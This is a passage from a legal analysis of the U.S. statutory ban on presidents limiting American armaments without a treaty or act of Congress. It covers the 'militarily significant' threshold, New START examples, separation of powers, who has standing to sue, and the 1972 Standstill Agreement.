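William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, was more specific in March 1995, when he told the committee that a violation of START II could be militarily significant only if it gave Russia a large number of extra warheads, "certainly measured in the many hundreds". The committee preferred a lower threshold and worried more about missiles and bombers than about warheads. It acknowledged that there was no consensus on a definition, but suggested that a significant violation would upset the strategic balance and require the United States to adjust its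 forces.

The committee also thought the United States could cope for a time even if Russia deployed as many as 2,500 additional warheads, because the United States could load more warheads onto its submarine missiles and return B-1B bombers to a nuclear role. Significance therefore depends partly on what other forces a country has and how quickly it can use them.

For conventional weapons, the numbers were much larger. In 1991 an analysis printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty accused the Soviet Union of failing to declare about 18,000 tanks, aircraft and other weapons. It called the deception militarily significant because counting the undeclared weapons would nearly double the number the Soviet Union had to give up, from 19,670 to 37,670.

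Others thought quality could matter as much as quantity. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and cited a new type of long-range missile, the SS-25, and missile-tracking radar as the most serious examples. A single advanced system can matter more than hundreds of old ones. The ban's wording allows for this, since it refers to limits that operate "in a militarily significant manner" and sets no number.

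These debates suggest asking whether a limit would force the United States to change its military forces in a way that affects what they can do. That test needs some adjustment, because an arms agreement usually restricts both countries, whereas a violation gives one of them an advantage. If the United States and Russia each agreed to scrap half their missiles, the balance between them might stay the same, but the United States would still have lost half its missiles. If only a change in the balance counted, presidents could agree to enormous cuts without approval as long as the other side made them too. Congress can hardly have intended that, so the size of the American reduction has to matter in itself.

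A better baseline than existing military plans is the forces the United States would be free to build without the agreement, at least where it might realistically want to build them. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) observes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to significantly change its planned nuclear forces. If a limit counted only when it changed those plans, many of the best-known arms agreements might not have needed approval.

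### An example with New START's numbers

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), it limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed launchers, meaning missiles and heavy bombers. Each country could have 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed.

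Suppose the United States still has 1,550 warheads on 700 launchers, and a president signs a binding agreement to reduce the warheads to 1,000. That would be a cut of 550 warheads, or about 35 percent, which is within the range of Perry's "many hundreds" and above the committee's lower threshold.

The cut to 1,000 warheads would also change the structure of the forces. With 1,550 warheads on 700 launchers, each launcher carries about 2.2 on average, and at that rate 1,000 warheads would fill only about 450 launchers. The Pentagon would have to retire some 250 launchers or put fewer warheads on each, and either choice would affect which targets it could threaten. The president would need a treaty or an act of Congress to commit the country to this cut.

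Suppose the president instead makes a binding promise to retire one obsolete launcher, about 0.14 percent of the deployed total. Even if the launcher carried eight warheads, they would make up only about half of one percent of the country's deployed warheads, and the country could probably move them to another missile. The promise would obligate the United States to reduce its armaments, but almost certainly not in a militarily significant manner, so the ban would not apply. The president would still need some other legal authority to make the agreement.

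Many cases would fall between these two. For example, retiring a submarine with 20 missile launchers would remove less than 3 percent of the deployed total, which might be too small to count by Perry's standard. The Senate committee might have disagreed, because it was more concerned about launchers and because submarines are hard for an enemy to find and destroy.

In this example, a binding promise to keep the old New START limits might be militarily significant even though it would not require the United States to remove any weapons. In 2023 a commission created by Congress argued that the United States should prepare to put more warheads on its existing launchers, partly because China was expanding its arsenal. Opponents of extending the limits said an extension would prevent this. If they were right, a promise to stay at 1,550 warheads would restrict American forces far more than a promise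 to scrap one old launcher.

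## Does the ban bind a president who acts on his own constitutional powers, and who could enforce it?

The ban probably applies to a president who relies only on constitutional powers, and Congress probably had the power to impose it. But a president's lawyers could use its wording to argue otherwise, and few people would have the right to sue a president who ignored it. In practice, the ban's effect depends mainly on the executive branch's willingness to follow it and on the pressure Congress can apply.

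### Action under an "Act" and action under the Constitution

Section 2573(b) prohibits action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". Suppose the president agrees with Russia to the binding cut in the earlier example, from 1,550 warheads to 1,000. The president asks for nobody's approval and cites no statute, only the constitutional powers to command the armed forces and represent the country abroad. On a narrow reading, the ban does not apply because the president has not acted "pursuant to" an Act. On a broad reading, it covers any binding agreement that significantly limits American arms, whatever authority the president claims.

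Most writers on the ban seem to assume the broad reading. Bunn and Rhinelander thought a president could make a binding arms agreement without Congress if the agreement did not limit American arms in a militarily significant way. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* states that both houses would need to pass legislation approving an executive agreement on nuclear cuts.

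Executive branch lawyers have written in similar terms. In 1988 Michael Matheson, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, discussed whether to submit arms control agreements as treaties or for approval by legislation, and concluded that neither the Act nor the Constitution dictated which of "these two options" a president should choose. The Department of Justice quoted him in its November 1996 opinion on congressional-executive agreements, and summarised the ban as allowing significant arms limits only by treaty or legislation. No prominent scholar or official seems to have defended the narrow reading in print.

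None of these writers discussed the words "any other Act", which weakens their support. Bunn and Rhinelander quoted the ban from the word "obligate" onwards, which left out the disputed phrase, and they mixed the 1961 and 1994 texts. The Department of Justice also omitted the phrase from its summary. Matheson wrote six years before Congress changed "law" to "Act".

The ban's exception for treaties is a better argument for the broad reading. Presidents make treaties under Article II of the Constitution, not under an Act of Congress. If the ban covered only action under statutes, it would not have applied to treaties anyway, and Congress would have had little reason to exempt them. The exception therefore suggests that Congress thought the ban covered action under the Constitution. This isn't conclusive, because drafters sometimes add unnecessary exceptions to be safe.

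Most arms negotiations also involve some action under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. The same chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the ban gives the Secretary of State, under the president's direction, "primary responsibility" for American participation in all international arms control negotiations. If the State Department negotiated the warhead deal, the government arguably acted "pursuant to this chapter", even if the president claimed constitutional authority to sign it. The president could send a White House envoy instead, or argue that the chapter only divides work among officials and does not grant the power to make agreements.

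The purpose of the 1961 rule also favours the broad reading. Thomas Morgan told the House in 1963 that the rule restrained the president, and the OLC accepted in 1972 that this was its purpose. A president who acts without Congress will normally rely on the Constitution, so a rule that exempted such action would miss the main case it was meant to cover. It would also be strange to require a new vote when a president has some support from an existing statute but not when he has none.

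On the narrow reading, the ban would still have some use. Congress has passed many laws that allow presidents to make agreements. The Congressional Research Service (2023) gives the example of the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the president provide military aid on "such terms and conditions as he may determine". The Yale law professor Oona Hathaway estimated in *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009) that agreements made under advance authority from Congress accounted for about 80 percent of the country's international legal commitments. She found that many of the laws granting this authority had become vague and open-ended. The ban would stop presidents from treating one of these laws as permission to disarm. The word "further" fits the narrow reading well, because the president would need a new law in addition to the existing one.

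Congress changed "law" to "Act" in 1994, which strengthened the narrow reading. By its own terms, the Constitution is part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but it is not an Act. Courts usually assume that Congress changes a law's words for a reason.

Congress also showed in October 1994, five months after the rewrite, that it could write a rule without this gap. The rule concerned the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Spring (1997) explains in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that Congress required any agreement that substantively changed the treaty to be made as a treaty. The rule applied to "any international agreement entered into by the President", so the source of the president's authority made no difference.

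But freeing presidents from the ban would have been a large concession to make by changing one word, and there is no sign that members of Congress thought they were making it. In the same rewrite they made both exceptions more precise, which would have been odd if they also meant to let presidents avoid the ban altogether. The broad reading therefore seems better, but the narrow one is plausible enough for a president's lawyers to adopt, and a court that cared more about the law's text than its purpose might accept it.

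### Whether Congress can restrict the president

Even if the ban applies, the president could argue that Congress had no right to impose it. Courts usually analyze such disputes using *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power depends partly on what Congress has done, and described three situations.

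| Jackson's category | What Congress has done | How the warhead deal could fall into it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | Congress passes a law approving the deal |
| Zone of twilight | Neither authorised nor prohibited it | The president signs alone, and the ban does not apply |
| Lowest ebb | Prohibited it, expressly or by implication | The president signs alone, and the ban applies |

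A president who acts against the will of Congress can win in court only by showing that the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot restrict. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) reports that a president seems to have won this way in the Supreme Court only once. The case, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), concerned a law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have Israel listed as their birthplace in their passports. The Court struck the law down because the president alone has the power to recognise foreign states, but stressed that its decision was narrow.

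The meaning of "any other Act" therefore also affects the constitutional argument. If the ban does not cover the warhead deal, the deal may fall into the zone of twilight, where the president has a better chance of winning in court. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), for example, the Supreme Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of American legal claims against Iran. The suspension carried out an agreement President Carter had made to free American hostages. Congress had not specifically authorised it, but had long accepted similar settlements. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as suggesting that Congress must prohibit a presidential action fairly specifically before a court will find the president's power at its lowest ebb.

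A president who limited American arms on his own authority would find it harder to show that Congress had accepted the practice. Matheson noted in 1988 that presidents had submitted all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades to the Senate as treaties. The exception was presumably the SALT I Interim Agreement, which both houses approved.

The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, is an older precedent, but it is poor evidence that presidents can make such agreements alone because the Senate consented to it in 1818. The Department of Justice nonetheless quotes a list that includes it among agreements made without Senate approval.

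Jackson's "lowest ebb" category also includes actions that Congress has prohibited by implication. Even if the ban's words do not quite cover the warhead deal, a court could decide that Congress had made its opposition clear enough to put the deal in that category.

### The president's powers and those of Congress

A president defending the deal would probably rely first on the power to command the armed forces. Presidents have made important agreements under this power, including the 1898 armistice that set the basis for ending the Spanish-American War. A commander must be able to agree to a ceasefire, which may require promising to pull heavy weapons back from the front. If the ban prevented such a promise during a war, the president would have a good argument that it was unconstitutional in that case.

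Congress, however, largely decides what forces the president has to command, including how many weapons they have, because the Constitution gives it the power to establish, fund and regulate the armed forces. In its November 1996 opinion, the Department of Justice relied on Congress's powers over war and defence to argue that Congress could authorise changes to arms treaties. It quoted Armen Vartian, who had studied how Congress approved the SALT agreements and thought Congress's power to legislate on arms control was "nearly unlimited". The Department was defending Congress's right to approve an agreement, but the same powers should also allow Congress to require its approval.

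The president could also rely on control over diplomacy. *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (2001), an OLC memorandum, makes this case in unusually broad terms. The OLC argued that the president alone decides whether to negotiate and on what subjects, and that any executive power the Constitution does not clearly assign belongs to the president, particularly in foreign affairs.

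Even if all this is right, the ban does not restrict negotiations. It applies only when the United States takes on an obligation, and at that point the Constitution gives the Senate a role in making treaties. The OLC accepted in the same memorandum that amending a treaty requires the Senate's consent. Given that, it would be hard to argue that presidents have an exclusive power to create new arms limits.

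Even without the ban, the president may not have the power to make the warhead deal alone. Hathaway argues that the law already places strict limits on sole executive agreements. She thought that the agreement on American troops in Iraq, made near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, clearly exceeded them. The Department of Justice wrote in 1996 that even if a president could end treaty obligations alone, it would not follow that a president could add to them alone. If so, the ban partly repeats what the Constitution requires.

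### The OLC's objection to the ABM Treaty bill

The executive branch did object to a somewhat similar rule in June 1996. The Senate was considering a defence bill under which any agreement that substantively modified the ABM Treaty would bind the United States only if it was made as a treaty. The bill treated adding countries to the ABM Treaty as a substantive change. The Clinton administration wanted Russia and other former Soviet republics to replace the Soviet Union in the treaty, and did not think it needed the Senate's consent.

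Walter Dellinger, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel, expressed "serious doubts" about the bill in its *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* (1996). He argued that the president's duty to carry out the law includes interpreting treaties and deciding whether they remain in force, and therefore deciding which countries inherit a treaty partner's obligations when it breaks up. He also relied on the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states, which he thought included deciding how far new states were bound by their predecessor's treaties.

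These arguments would give little support to a president who wanted to cut warheads on his own. The cut would be a new obligation rather than an interpretation of an old one, and it would not depend on which foreign states the United States recognised. Dellinger did not claim that a president could substantively amend the ABM Treaty without approval. He objected that the bill treated the replacement of the Soviet Union as an amendment, which in his view it need not be.

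He did not mention section 2573(b) either. In its November 1996 opinion, the OLC cited the ban without objecting to it. The opinion's first footnote cites the June memorandum, so the OLC had the earlier dispute in mind. Its silence is some evidence that it did not see the same problem in the ban, though nobody had asked it whether the ban was constitutional.

Dellinger's reasoning could be more useful if a president described a new limit as an interpretation of an existing treaty. Suppose a treaty capped the number of "heavy bombers", and a president agreed with the other country that the term covered a new type of armed drone. The president could claim an exclusive power to interpret the treaty. Members of Congress could reply that the government had accepted a new limit on American weapons and was calling it an interpretation to avoid a vote.

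### The law against leaving NATO

In 2023 Congress prohibited the president from withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty, which established NATO, without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes this as the first law to prohibit a president from unilaterally leaving a Senate-approved treaty. Like section 2573(b), it lets the president choose whether to seek approval from the Senate or the whole Congress. But Congress addressed the NATO prohibition directly to the president and did not limit it to action taken under an Act, so a president could not avoid it by relying on constitutional powers instead.

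The executive branch had already rejected the idea that Congress can limit withdrawal from treaties, as the NATO law does. In 2019 Congress required the president to give it at least 120 days' notice before announcing withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies. The Trump administration announced the withdrawal in 2020 without giving that notice. The OLC argued that the requirement was unconstitutional because the president has an exclusive power to leave treaties. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier public claim by the executive branch that this power was exclusive. If the OLC is right, Congress presumably cannot prohibit withdrawal from NATO either.

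Congress has also prohibited the use of federal money to announce that the United States is leaving NATO. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) quotes the executive branch's response that such laws conflict with the president's exclusive powers as commander in chief and the nation's sole representative abroad. A president could make the same argument against the ban on limiting arms without a treaty or statute.

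The ban should be easier to defend than the NATO law. The Constitution says how the country makes treaties but not who may end them. Presidents have ended treaties on their own since 1899, when the McKinley administration terminated parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland, and this became the usual practice in the twentieth century. But they have usually asked the Senate or Congress to approve significant arms limits. A new limit also restricts the forces that Congress has the power to raise, whereas leaving an arms treaty usually gives Congress more freedom to decide what to build.

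Still, the Open Skies withdrawal showed that a president might disregard an arms control statute and rely on the OLC to defend the decision. Whether the ban is constitutional may therefore matter less than whether anyone can get a court to rule on it.

### Who could go to court

No court seems to have applied the ban to an arms agreement. A plaintiff would need standing, which means showing a particular injury that the violation caused and that a court could remedy. If a president gave up 550 warheads, Americans might be less safe, but they would all share that injury, so a court would probably dismiss a case brought by an ordinary citizen.

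Members of Congress have also had little success in court. In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), a federal court dismissed a challenge by members of the House to President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, partly because they lacked standing. The House or Senate might have a stronger claim if it sued as a body, but a majority of its members would have to support the suit, which is unlikely when the president's party controls the chamber.

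A defence company that lost a contract to build missiles would have a more concrete injury. Even then, a court might be able to compensate it without deciding whether the arms agreement was lawful.

An AI agreement could be easier to challenge in court than a warhead cut. If the government stopped a company from buying chips or starting a training run to carry out the agreement, the company could point to its own financial loss. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources*, a recent case with large effects abroad. *The Iran Deal* (2026), an essay from Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, treats the case as an exception to the general rule that presidents win in foreign affairs, and notes that such challenges are possible when somebody has standing.

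A plaintiff with standing would also have to overcome the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to Congress and the president. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, and four justices considered the dispute a political question.

Congress had not passed a law forbidding Carter to end that treaty. Courts have more reason to intervene when a statute does apply. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier stage of the Jerusalem passport dispute, the Supreme Court held that judges could decide whether a statute unconstitutionally interfered with the president's powers. A court could decide the same question about section 2573(b), after deciding what "any other Act" means.

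The Congressional Research Service thinks standing may be a larger obstacle to a case about NATO withdrawal than the political question doctrine. The same is probably true of a case about the ban. *The Iran Deal* concludes that the NATO law is lawful but that it is "far from clear" anyone could sue to enforce it.

Even if a challenger won in an American court, the United States might still have an obligation to Russia. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a country from using its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. The United States has not ratified the convention, but American officials often treat it as a statement of customary international law. The convention makes a narrow exception when a government has obviously violated a fundamental domestic rule about who can make treaties. The United States could argue that the ban is such a rule. Russia might reply that it could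 not be expected to settle a dispute about the word "Act" that American lawyers had not settled themselves.

### How Congress could enforce the ban without a court

The executive branch's own lawyers would be the first to apply the ban. Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) do not bind Congress or the courts, but the executive branch has traditionally treated them as binding on itself. An OLC opinion that accepted the broad reading would make it hard for a president to sign the warhead deal alone. But the OLC can change its position, and its 2020 claim about treaty withdrawal went further than the executive branch had gone before.

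**Control of spending** gives Congress some influence over an agreement after a president has signed it. In early 1996 Congress prohibited spending to carry out a planned agreement defining which missile defences the ABM Treaty covered, unless the agreement met standards it had set or received later approval. Bunn and Rhinelander acknowledged that arms control measures made without legislative approval are vulnerable to later laws and budget decisions.

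Congress's control of spending works better against some limits than others. Dismantling warheads and receiving inspectors cost money, so Congress can obstruct them by refusing to pay. Leaving a missile unbuilt costs nothing, but Congress can respond by ordering the military to keep certain forces, as it has with a law requiring the navy to have at least 11 operational aircraft carriers. A president who promised Russia to keep only eight could not carry out the promise without breaking that law, even if section 2573(b) did not apply. Hathaway nevertheless argues that control of spending is not a sufficient check on presidents' power to make agreements.

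**Hearings and resolutions** can do political damage to a president who ignores the ban. In 1976 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on a resolution declaring that significant military commitments to other countries should go to the Senate as treaties. The resolution only expressed the Senate's opinion, so it would not have bound the president. In 1997 Spring recommended hearings and a series of speeches in the Senate to make the Clinton administration defend its plans for the ABM Treaty.

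Congress has more influence when the president needs something else from it. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton to Submit ABM Amendments' to the Senate* reports that President Clinton agreed to seek approval for the ABM Treaty's new parties after the Senate made this a condition of approving changes to another arms treaty.

**New legislation** could remove the doubt about "any other Act" by amending the ban to cover any binding agreement a president makes, whatever authority the president claims. Congress could also pass what the Congressional Research Service calls a "report-and-wait" law, which would require the president to send an agreement to Congress and wait before putting it into effect. Under a 2015 law on nuclear agreements with Iran, for example, Congress can delay sanctions relief while it reviews a deal.

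The president can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. If every member votes, that takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The ban requires the president to win a vote first, but a president who ignores it can keep the agreement unless opponents get a case into court, withhold money that the agreement needs, or override a veto.

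## What counts as approval by the Senate or Congress?

A treaty with the Senate's consent satisfies the ban, and so does a law that expressly approves an arms agreement. It is less clear whether a president can observe a limit before the vote, or rely on a law that Congress passed for another purpose. The Senate has maintained since 1991 that significant arms limits should be made by treaty, although section 2573(b) allows either method.

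### Three agreements in 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two systems for defending against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) limited offensive missiles for five years. It barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, and it capped their missile submarines and the launchers on them. The United States could go from 41 submarines to 44, and from 656 launchers to 710, if it retired one older launcher for each one it added. The Soviet Union could have up to 62 submarines and 950 launchers.

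Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate, which consented on August 3. He sent the Interim Agreement to both houses, and on September 30 he signed their joint resolution approving it. Both agreements came into force on October 3.

That left a little over four months in which either country could have rushed to start construction. On May 6 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, had offered to observe both agreements from the day of signature. The American delegation had accepted two weeks later, on the understanding that neither country would do anything the agreements would prohibit once they were in force. This arrangement, which became known as the Standstill Agreement, would last unless one country announced that it did not intend to go ahead with the agreements.

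| Agreement | What it limited | Who approved it, besides the president | When the limits began |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Two thirds of the senators present | October 3, 1972 |
| Interim Agreement | Land-based missile launchers and missile submarines | Both houses of Congress, by joint resolution | October 3, 1972 |
| Standstill Agreement | Whatever the other two would limit | Nobody | May 26, 1972 |

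The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement clearly satisfied section 33. The Standstill Agreement did so less clearly, because it seemed to oblige the United States to limit its weapons before either vote. Because of the agreement, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird suspended construction of a missile defence site that Congress had funded at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

### The OLC's defence of the standstill

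The White House counsel asked the Justice Department's OLC whether the standstill broke the law. In *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (June 12, 1972), the OLC concluded that one could reasonably think the standstill did not. The OLC had not seen the text of the standstill and worked from a summary written for Congress.

The OLC argued from the purpose of section 33 that Nixon, who had promised Congress a "full partnership", was not acting alone. The standstill was also easy to end. If Congress had rejected the Interim Agreement, Nixon could have announced that he would not go ahead, and the limit would have lapsed. But section 33 made no exception for presidents who had asked for approval and not yet received it.

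The OLC also relied on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars a country that has signed a treaty from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" while ratification is pending. The OLC treated this rule as a generally recognised principle of international law, so in its view the standstill only recorded a duty that the United States already had.

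This argument understates what the standstill required. Starting work on a single missile launcher would hardly have defeated the purpose of the Interim Agreement, but the standstill prohibited it. The argument also creates a new difficulty, because if signing an arms agreement creates a duty not to build weapons, the signature obligates the country to limit its arms before anyone has approved the limit.

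The OLC's most technical argument concerned the words "pursuant to". Section 33 required the president to act "pursuant to the treaty making power of the President", which did not mean that every arms limit had to be made by treaty. The president alone negotiates treaties, so the OLC reasoned that this power includes some steps he can take without the Senate. One is a *modus vivendi*, a temporary arrangement that keeps things as they are until a treaty replaces it. The OLC thought the standstill was a step of this kind.

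That reasoning fits the ABM Treaty better than the Interim Agreement, which Nixon did not send to the Senate as a treaty. The Interim Agreement depended on the exception for legislation, which required Congress to have "authorized" the limit, and Congress had not yet done so in June 1972. The OLC did not discuss this difference, but it might have argued that the president's power to negotiate covers every international agreement, whatever form the approval later takes.

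Finally, the OLC cited a rule that courts should not read an act of Congress as violating international law if another reading is possible. That rule supports the OLC's reading only if section 33 was ambiguous. The OLC acknowledged a possible "technical argument to the contrary", that the standstill might be an obligation to limit American arms without a treaty or statute. But that argument seems to rest on the ordinary meaning of section 33, and the OLC never fully answered it.

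The White House also asked whether Nixon could stop work on weapons that Congress had funded, and the OLC thought he could. The government could cancel its contracts or pay damages, and laws that provide money usually permit spending without requiring it. Even if Congress had meant the spending to be mandatory, the OLC thought a president could withhold money for defence and foreign affairs. President Truman, for example, had declined in 1949 to spend $614 million that Congress had added to enlarge the Air Force. Congress restricted this practice in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, so a president would now find it harder to halt a weapons programme for a standstill like Nixon's.

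### Whether a standstill would be lawful today

The 1994 rewrite weakened the OLC's argument, but a president's lawyers could still make it. Section 2573(b) now cites the Constitution's treaty clause by number, but the OLC had already traced the president's independent negotiating powers to that clause, and the words "pursuant to" are still in the law.

They would have more trouble with the idea of a *modus vivendi*. The OLC's authorities included *United States v. Belmont* (1937), in which the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that President Franklin Roosevelt had made with the Soviet Union without the Senate's consent. Such agreements rest on the president's wider powers over foreign affairs, but the 1994 text refers only to the power to make treaties. The reference to "the enactment of" legislation would be another obstacle.

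The 1994 threshold would help the president, because a four-month freeze might not be militarily significant, especially if the armed forces had planned no construction during it. A longer freeze could be significant. In 1976, President Ford sent the Senate the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate did not consent until 1990, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the United States observed the limit in the meantime. If a binding standstill could last that long, a president could use one in place of a treaty that the Senate was unwilling to approve. The OLC had described Nixon's standstill as preserving the status quo until "eventual" approval, so its reasoning becomes less persuasive as approval becomes less likely.

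The Senate can also refuse its consent. After it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States would continue to "live up to the conditions of the treaty". Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, replied that the vote had released the country from any obligation that came with signing. Lott's position fits the OLC's 1972 reasoning better, because a temporary arrangement has little justification once the Senate has refused consent, although a president who hoped for a second vote could disagree.

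Congress can prevent the United States from observing a treaty before it comes into force. Starting in fiscal year 1998, it barred spending on retiring or dismantling nuclear weapons that START I allowed but START II would eliminate, until START II came into force. The Senate had already consented to START II, but the Russian parliament had not approved it. Many members of Congress thought Russia would have more reason to approve the treaty if the United States kept these weapons until then, and the Clinton administration agreed.

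### What counts as "further affirmative legislation"

The joint resolution on the Interim Agreement is the clearest example of legislation that satisfies the requirement. Congress passed it for that particular agreement, after the president had signed the agreement but before it came into force. It could be harder to tell whether other laws satisfy the requirement.

**Advance authority** should count as approval if Congress gives it clearly. In its November 1996 opinion on congressional-executive agreements, the Department of Justice wrote that authorising something means granting authority before the action has legal effect, so it saw no difference between authorisation and "pre-authorisation". For example, Congress could pass a law allowing the president to agree with Russia on a limit of 1,000 warheads or more. The president could then make a binding agreement at 1,100 without a second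 vote.

Approval after an agreement has taken effect is a weaker basis. In 1953 President Eisenhower agreed, apparently without authorisation from Congress, to give up the rights over the Amami Islands that the United States had acquired under its peace treaty with Japan. The Department of Justice argued that Congress implicitly approved this seven years later, in a law on economic development in the nearby Ryukyu Islands. That argument would be hard to make for an arms limit. The ban's phrase "no action shall be taken" without authorisation suggests that approval must come first, and the word "affirmative" suggests that Congress must do more than imply it.

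President Ford followed a safer procedure in 1975, when he agreed with Egypt and Israel that Americans would help run an early-warning system in the Sinai desert. The agreements came into force on the day he signed the law approving them. They did not limit American arms, but a president could use the same timing for an agreement that did.

**An older general law** is unlikely to be enough. "Further" must at least mean later than the ban, so laws that Congress passed before 1961 don't count. Congress used the word again in 1994, so a cautious president would look for a law passed after that. The ban doesn't expressly require Congress to name a particular agreement, so a president might rely on a recent law that authorised something as general as "agreements to reduce the risk of war". But if that were enough, Congress could authorise disarmament without realising it. In 1963, Thomas Morgan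 assured the House that an obligation to disarm would need a majority vote in both houses. His assurance makes sense only if members know they are voting on arms limits, though they would not necessarily have to vote on the final text.

**An appropriation**, a law that provides money, could count in some circumstances. Like any other law, it needs the approval of both houses and either the president's signature or a vote to override a veto. Congress can also exclude appropriations explicitly, as it did in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which bars inferring permission to send troops into hostilities from an appropriation unless the appropriation specifically grants it. The ban on arms limits has no similar provision.

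If Congress provides $200 million "to carry out the agreement with Russia limiting deployed warheads to 1,000", it shows that it knew about the agreement and wanted to put it into effect. That appropriation should satisfy the ban if Congress passes it before the limit becomes binding. If Congress instead provides $200 million to dismantle old warheads, it has agreed to pay for the work but not to make it an obligation to Russia. The OLC's own description of appropriations in 1972 supports this distinction. If an appropriation usually leaves the president free not to spend the money, it is weak evidence that Congress wanted to make the reductions compulsory.

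Congress has used appropriations to support disarmament. In 1991 it created a programme to help former Soviet states store, transport and eliminate nuclear and other weapons. The executive branch signed many agreements with the recipient countries without seeking the Senate's consent. But the weapons belonged to other countries, so the agreements did not limit the armaments "of the United States".

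### What the Supreme Court and the OLC have said about the two routes

*Weinberger v. Rossi* concerned a law that prohibited discrimination against Americans in hiring at overseas military bases unless a "treaty" allowed it. The Supreme Court held that executive agreements giving preference to local workers counted as treaties under that law, as Koplow noted in *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (1989).

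The decision gives a president little support for reading the ban's treaty exception the same way. The Court explained that Congress had used the word "treaty" inconsistently, and gave the Arms Control and Disarmament Act as an example of a law that explicitly referred to Article II treaties. This was not part of the holding, and the Court did not examine section 33 in detail. Still, the remark suggests that the narrow reading of the exception was the natural one even before Congress cited the treaty clause by number in 1994.

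The Court had implied in the case that Congress could override an international agreement if it made its intention clear enough. In November 1996, the OLC also reasoned from this that Congress must have some power to authorise the president to change international obligations, including those in an arms control treaty.

The OLC's evidence included section 2573(b), which it described as a law that permits a congressional-executive agreement "as an alternative to the treaty-making process". Citing Armen Vartian's study of the SALT agreements, it added that neither house had regarded section 33 as infringing the Senate's treaty power. The Senate had also accepted this alternative when it passed the original Act in 1961.

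The OLC found an even earlier precedent in the Connally Resolution of 1943, in which the Senate supported American membership of an international organisation to prevent aggression. Under the resolution, the United States would act through its "constitutional processes", which senators understood to mean either a treaty or a majority vote in both houses. The Senate proposed almost the same phrase in 1963 when it tried to loosen the ban, and some senators may have thought it would still require one of those two votes. If so, they were less willing to give up control than the wording suggests, though a president could still have read it more loosely.

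In 1985 the House's general counsel took the same view as the executive branch, advising the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States could make an arms accord as a congressional-executive agreement. The House had an interest in this conclusion because it has no vote on treaties.

The OLC acknowledged in a footnote that Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, had argued in 1995 that the treaty clause is exclusive. If Tribe is right, an important arms agreement approved by an act of Congress could satisfy the statute and still be unconstitutional. But the Interim Agreement is a strong precedent against this view, because the Senate itself voted for the joint resolution.

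### The Senate's declarations since 1991

The Senate first objected formally to the alternative route in November 1991, when it consented to the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It declared that it intended to approve agreements only as treaties if they limited American forces in a militarily significant manner. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate repeated this position when it consented to START I in 1992 and START II in 1996, and reaffirmed its role in arms control when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

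The Senate's resolution on the CFE Treaty distinguished between conditions, which it called "binding upon the Executive", and declarations, which only "express the intent of the Senate". It put its claim about arms limits among the declarations, so even by the Senate's own definitions, the claim did not bind the president.

The Senate had been less strict in 1988, when it approved the INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It required the president to get its approval before adopting a new interpretation of the treaty, but allowed that approval to come through either another treaty or "the enactment of a statute". The Department of Justice later cited this condition as evidence that a statute could authorise changes to an arms treaty. The 1988 condition and the 1991 declaration are not strictly inconsistent, because the first concerned the interpretation of existing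 treaties and the second concerned new limits. Together, they suggest that senators cared most about stopping the president from acting alone.

The House has resisted similar claims on other subjects. In 1989 the Senate adopted a provision that any boundary agreement with the Soviet Union should be submitted to it as a treaty. After negotiations with the House, the final version called for boundary agreements to go to "the Congress" and referred to the responsibilities of both houses. The House would presumably object just as strongly to a law that removed its role in arms agreements.

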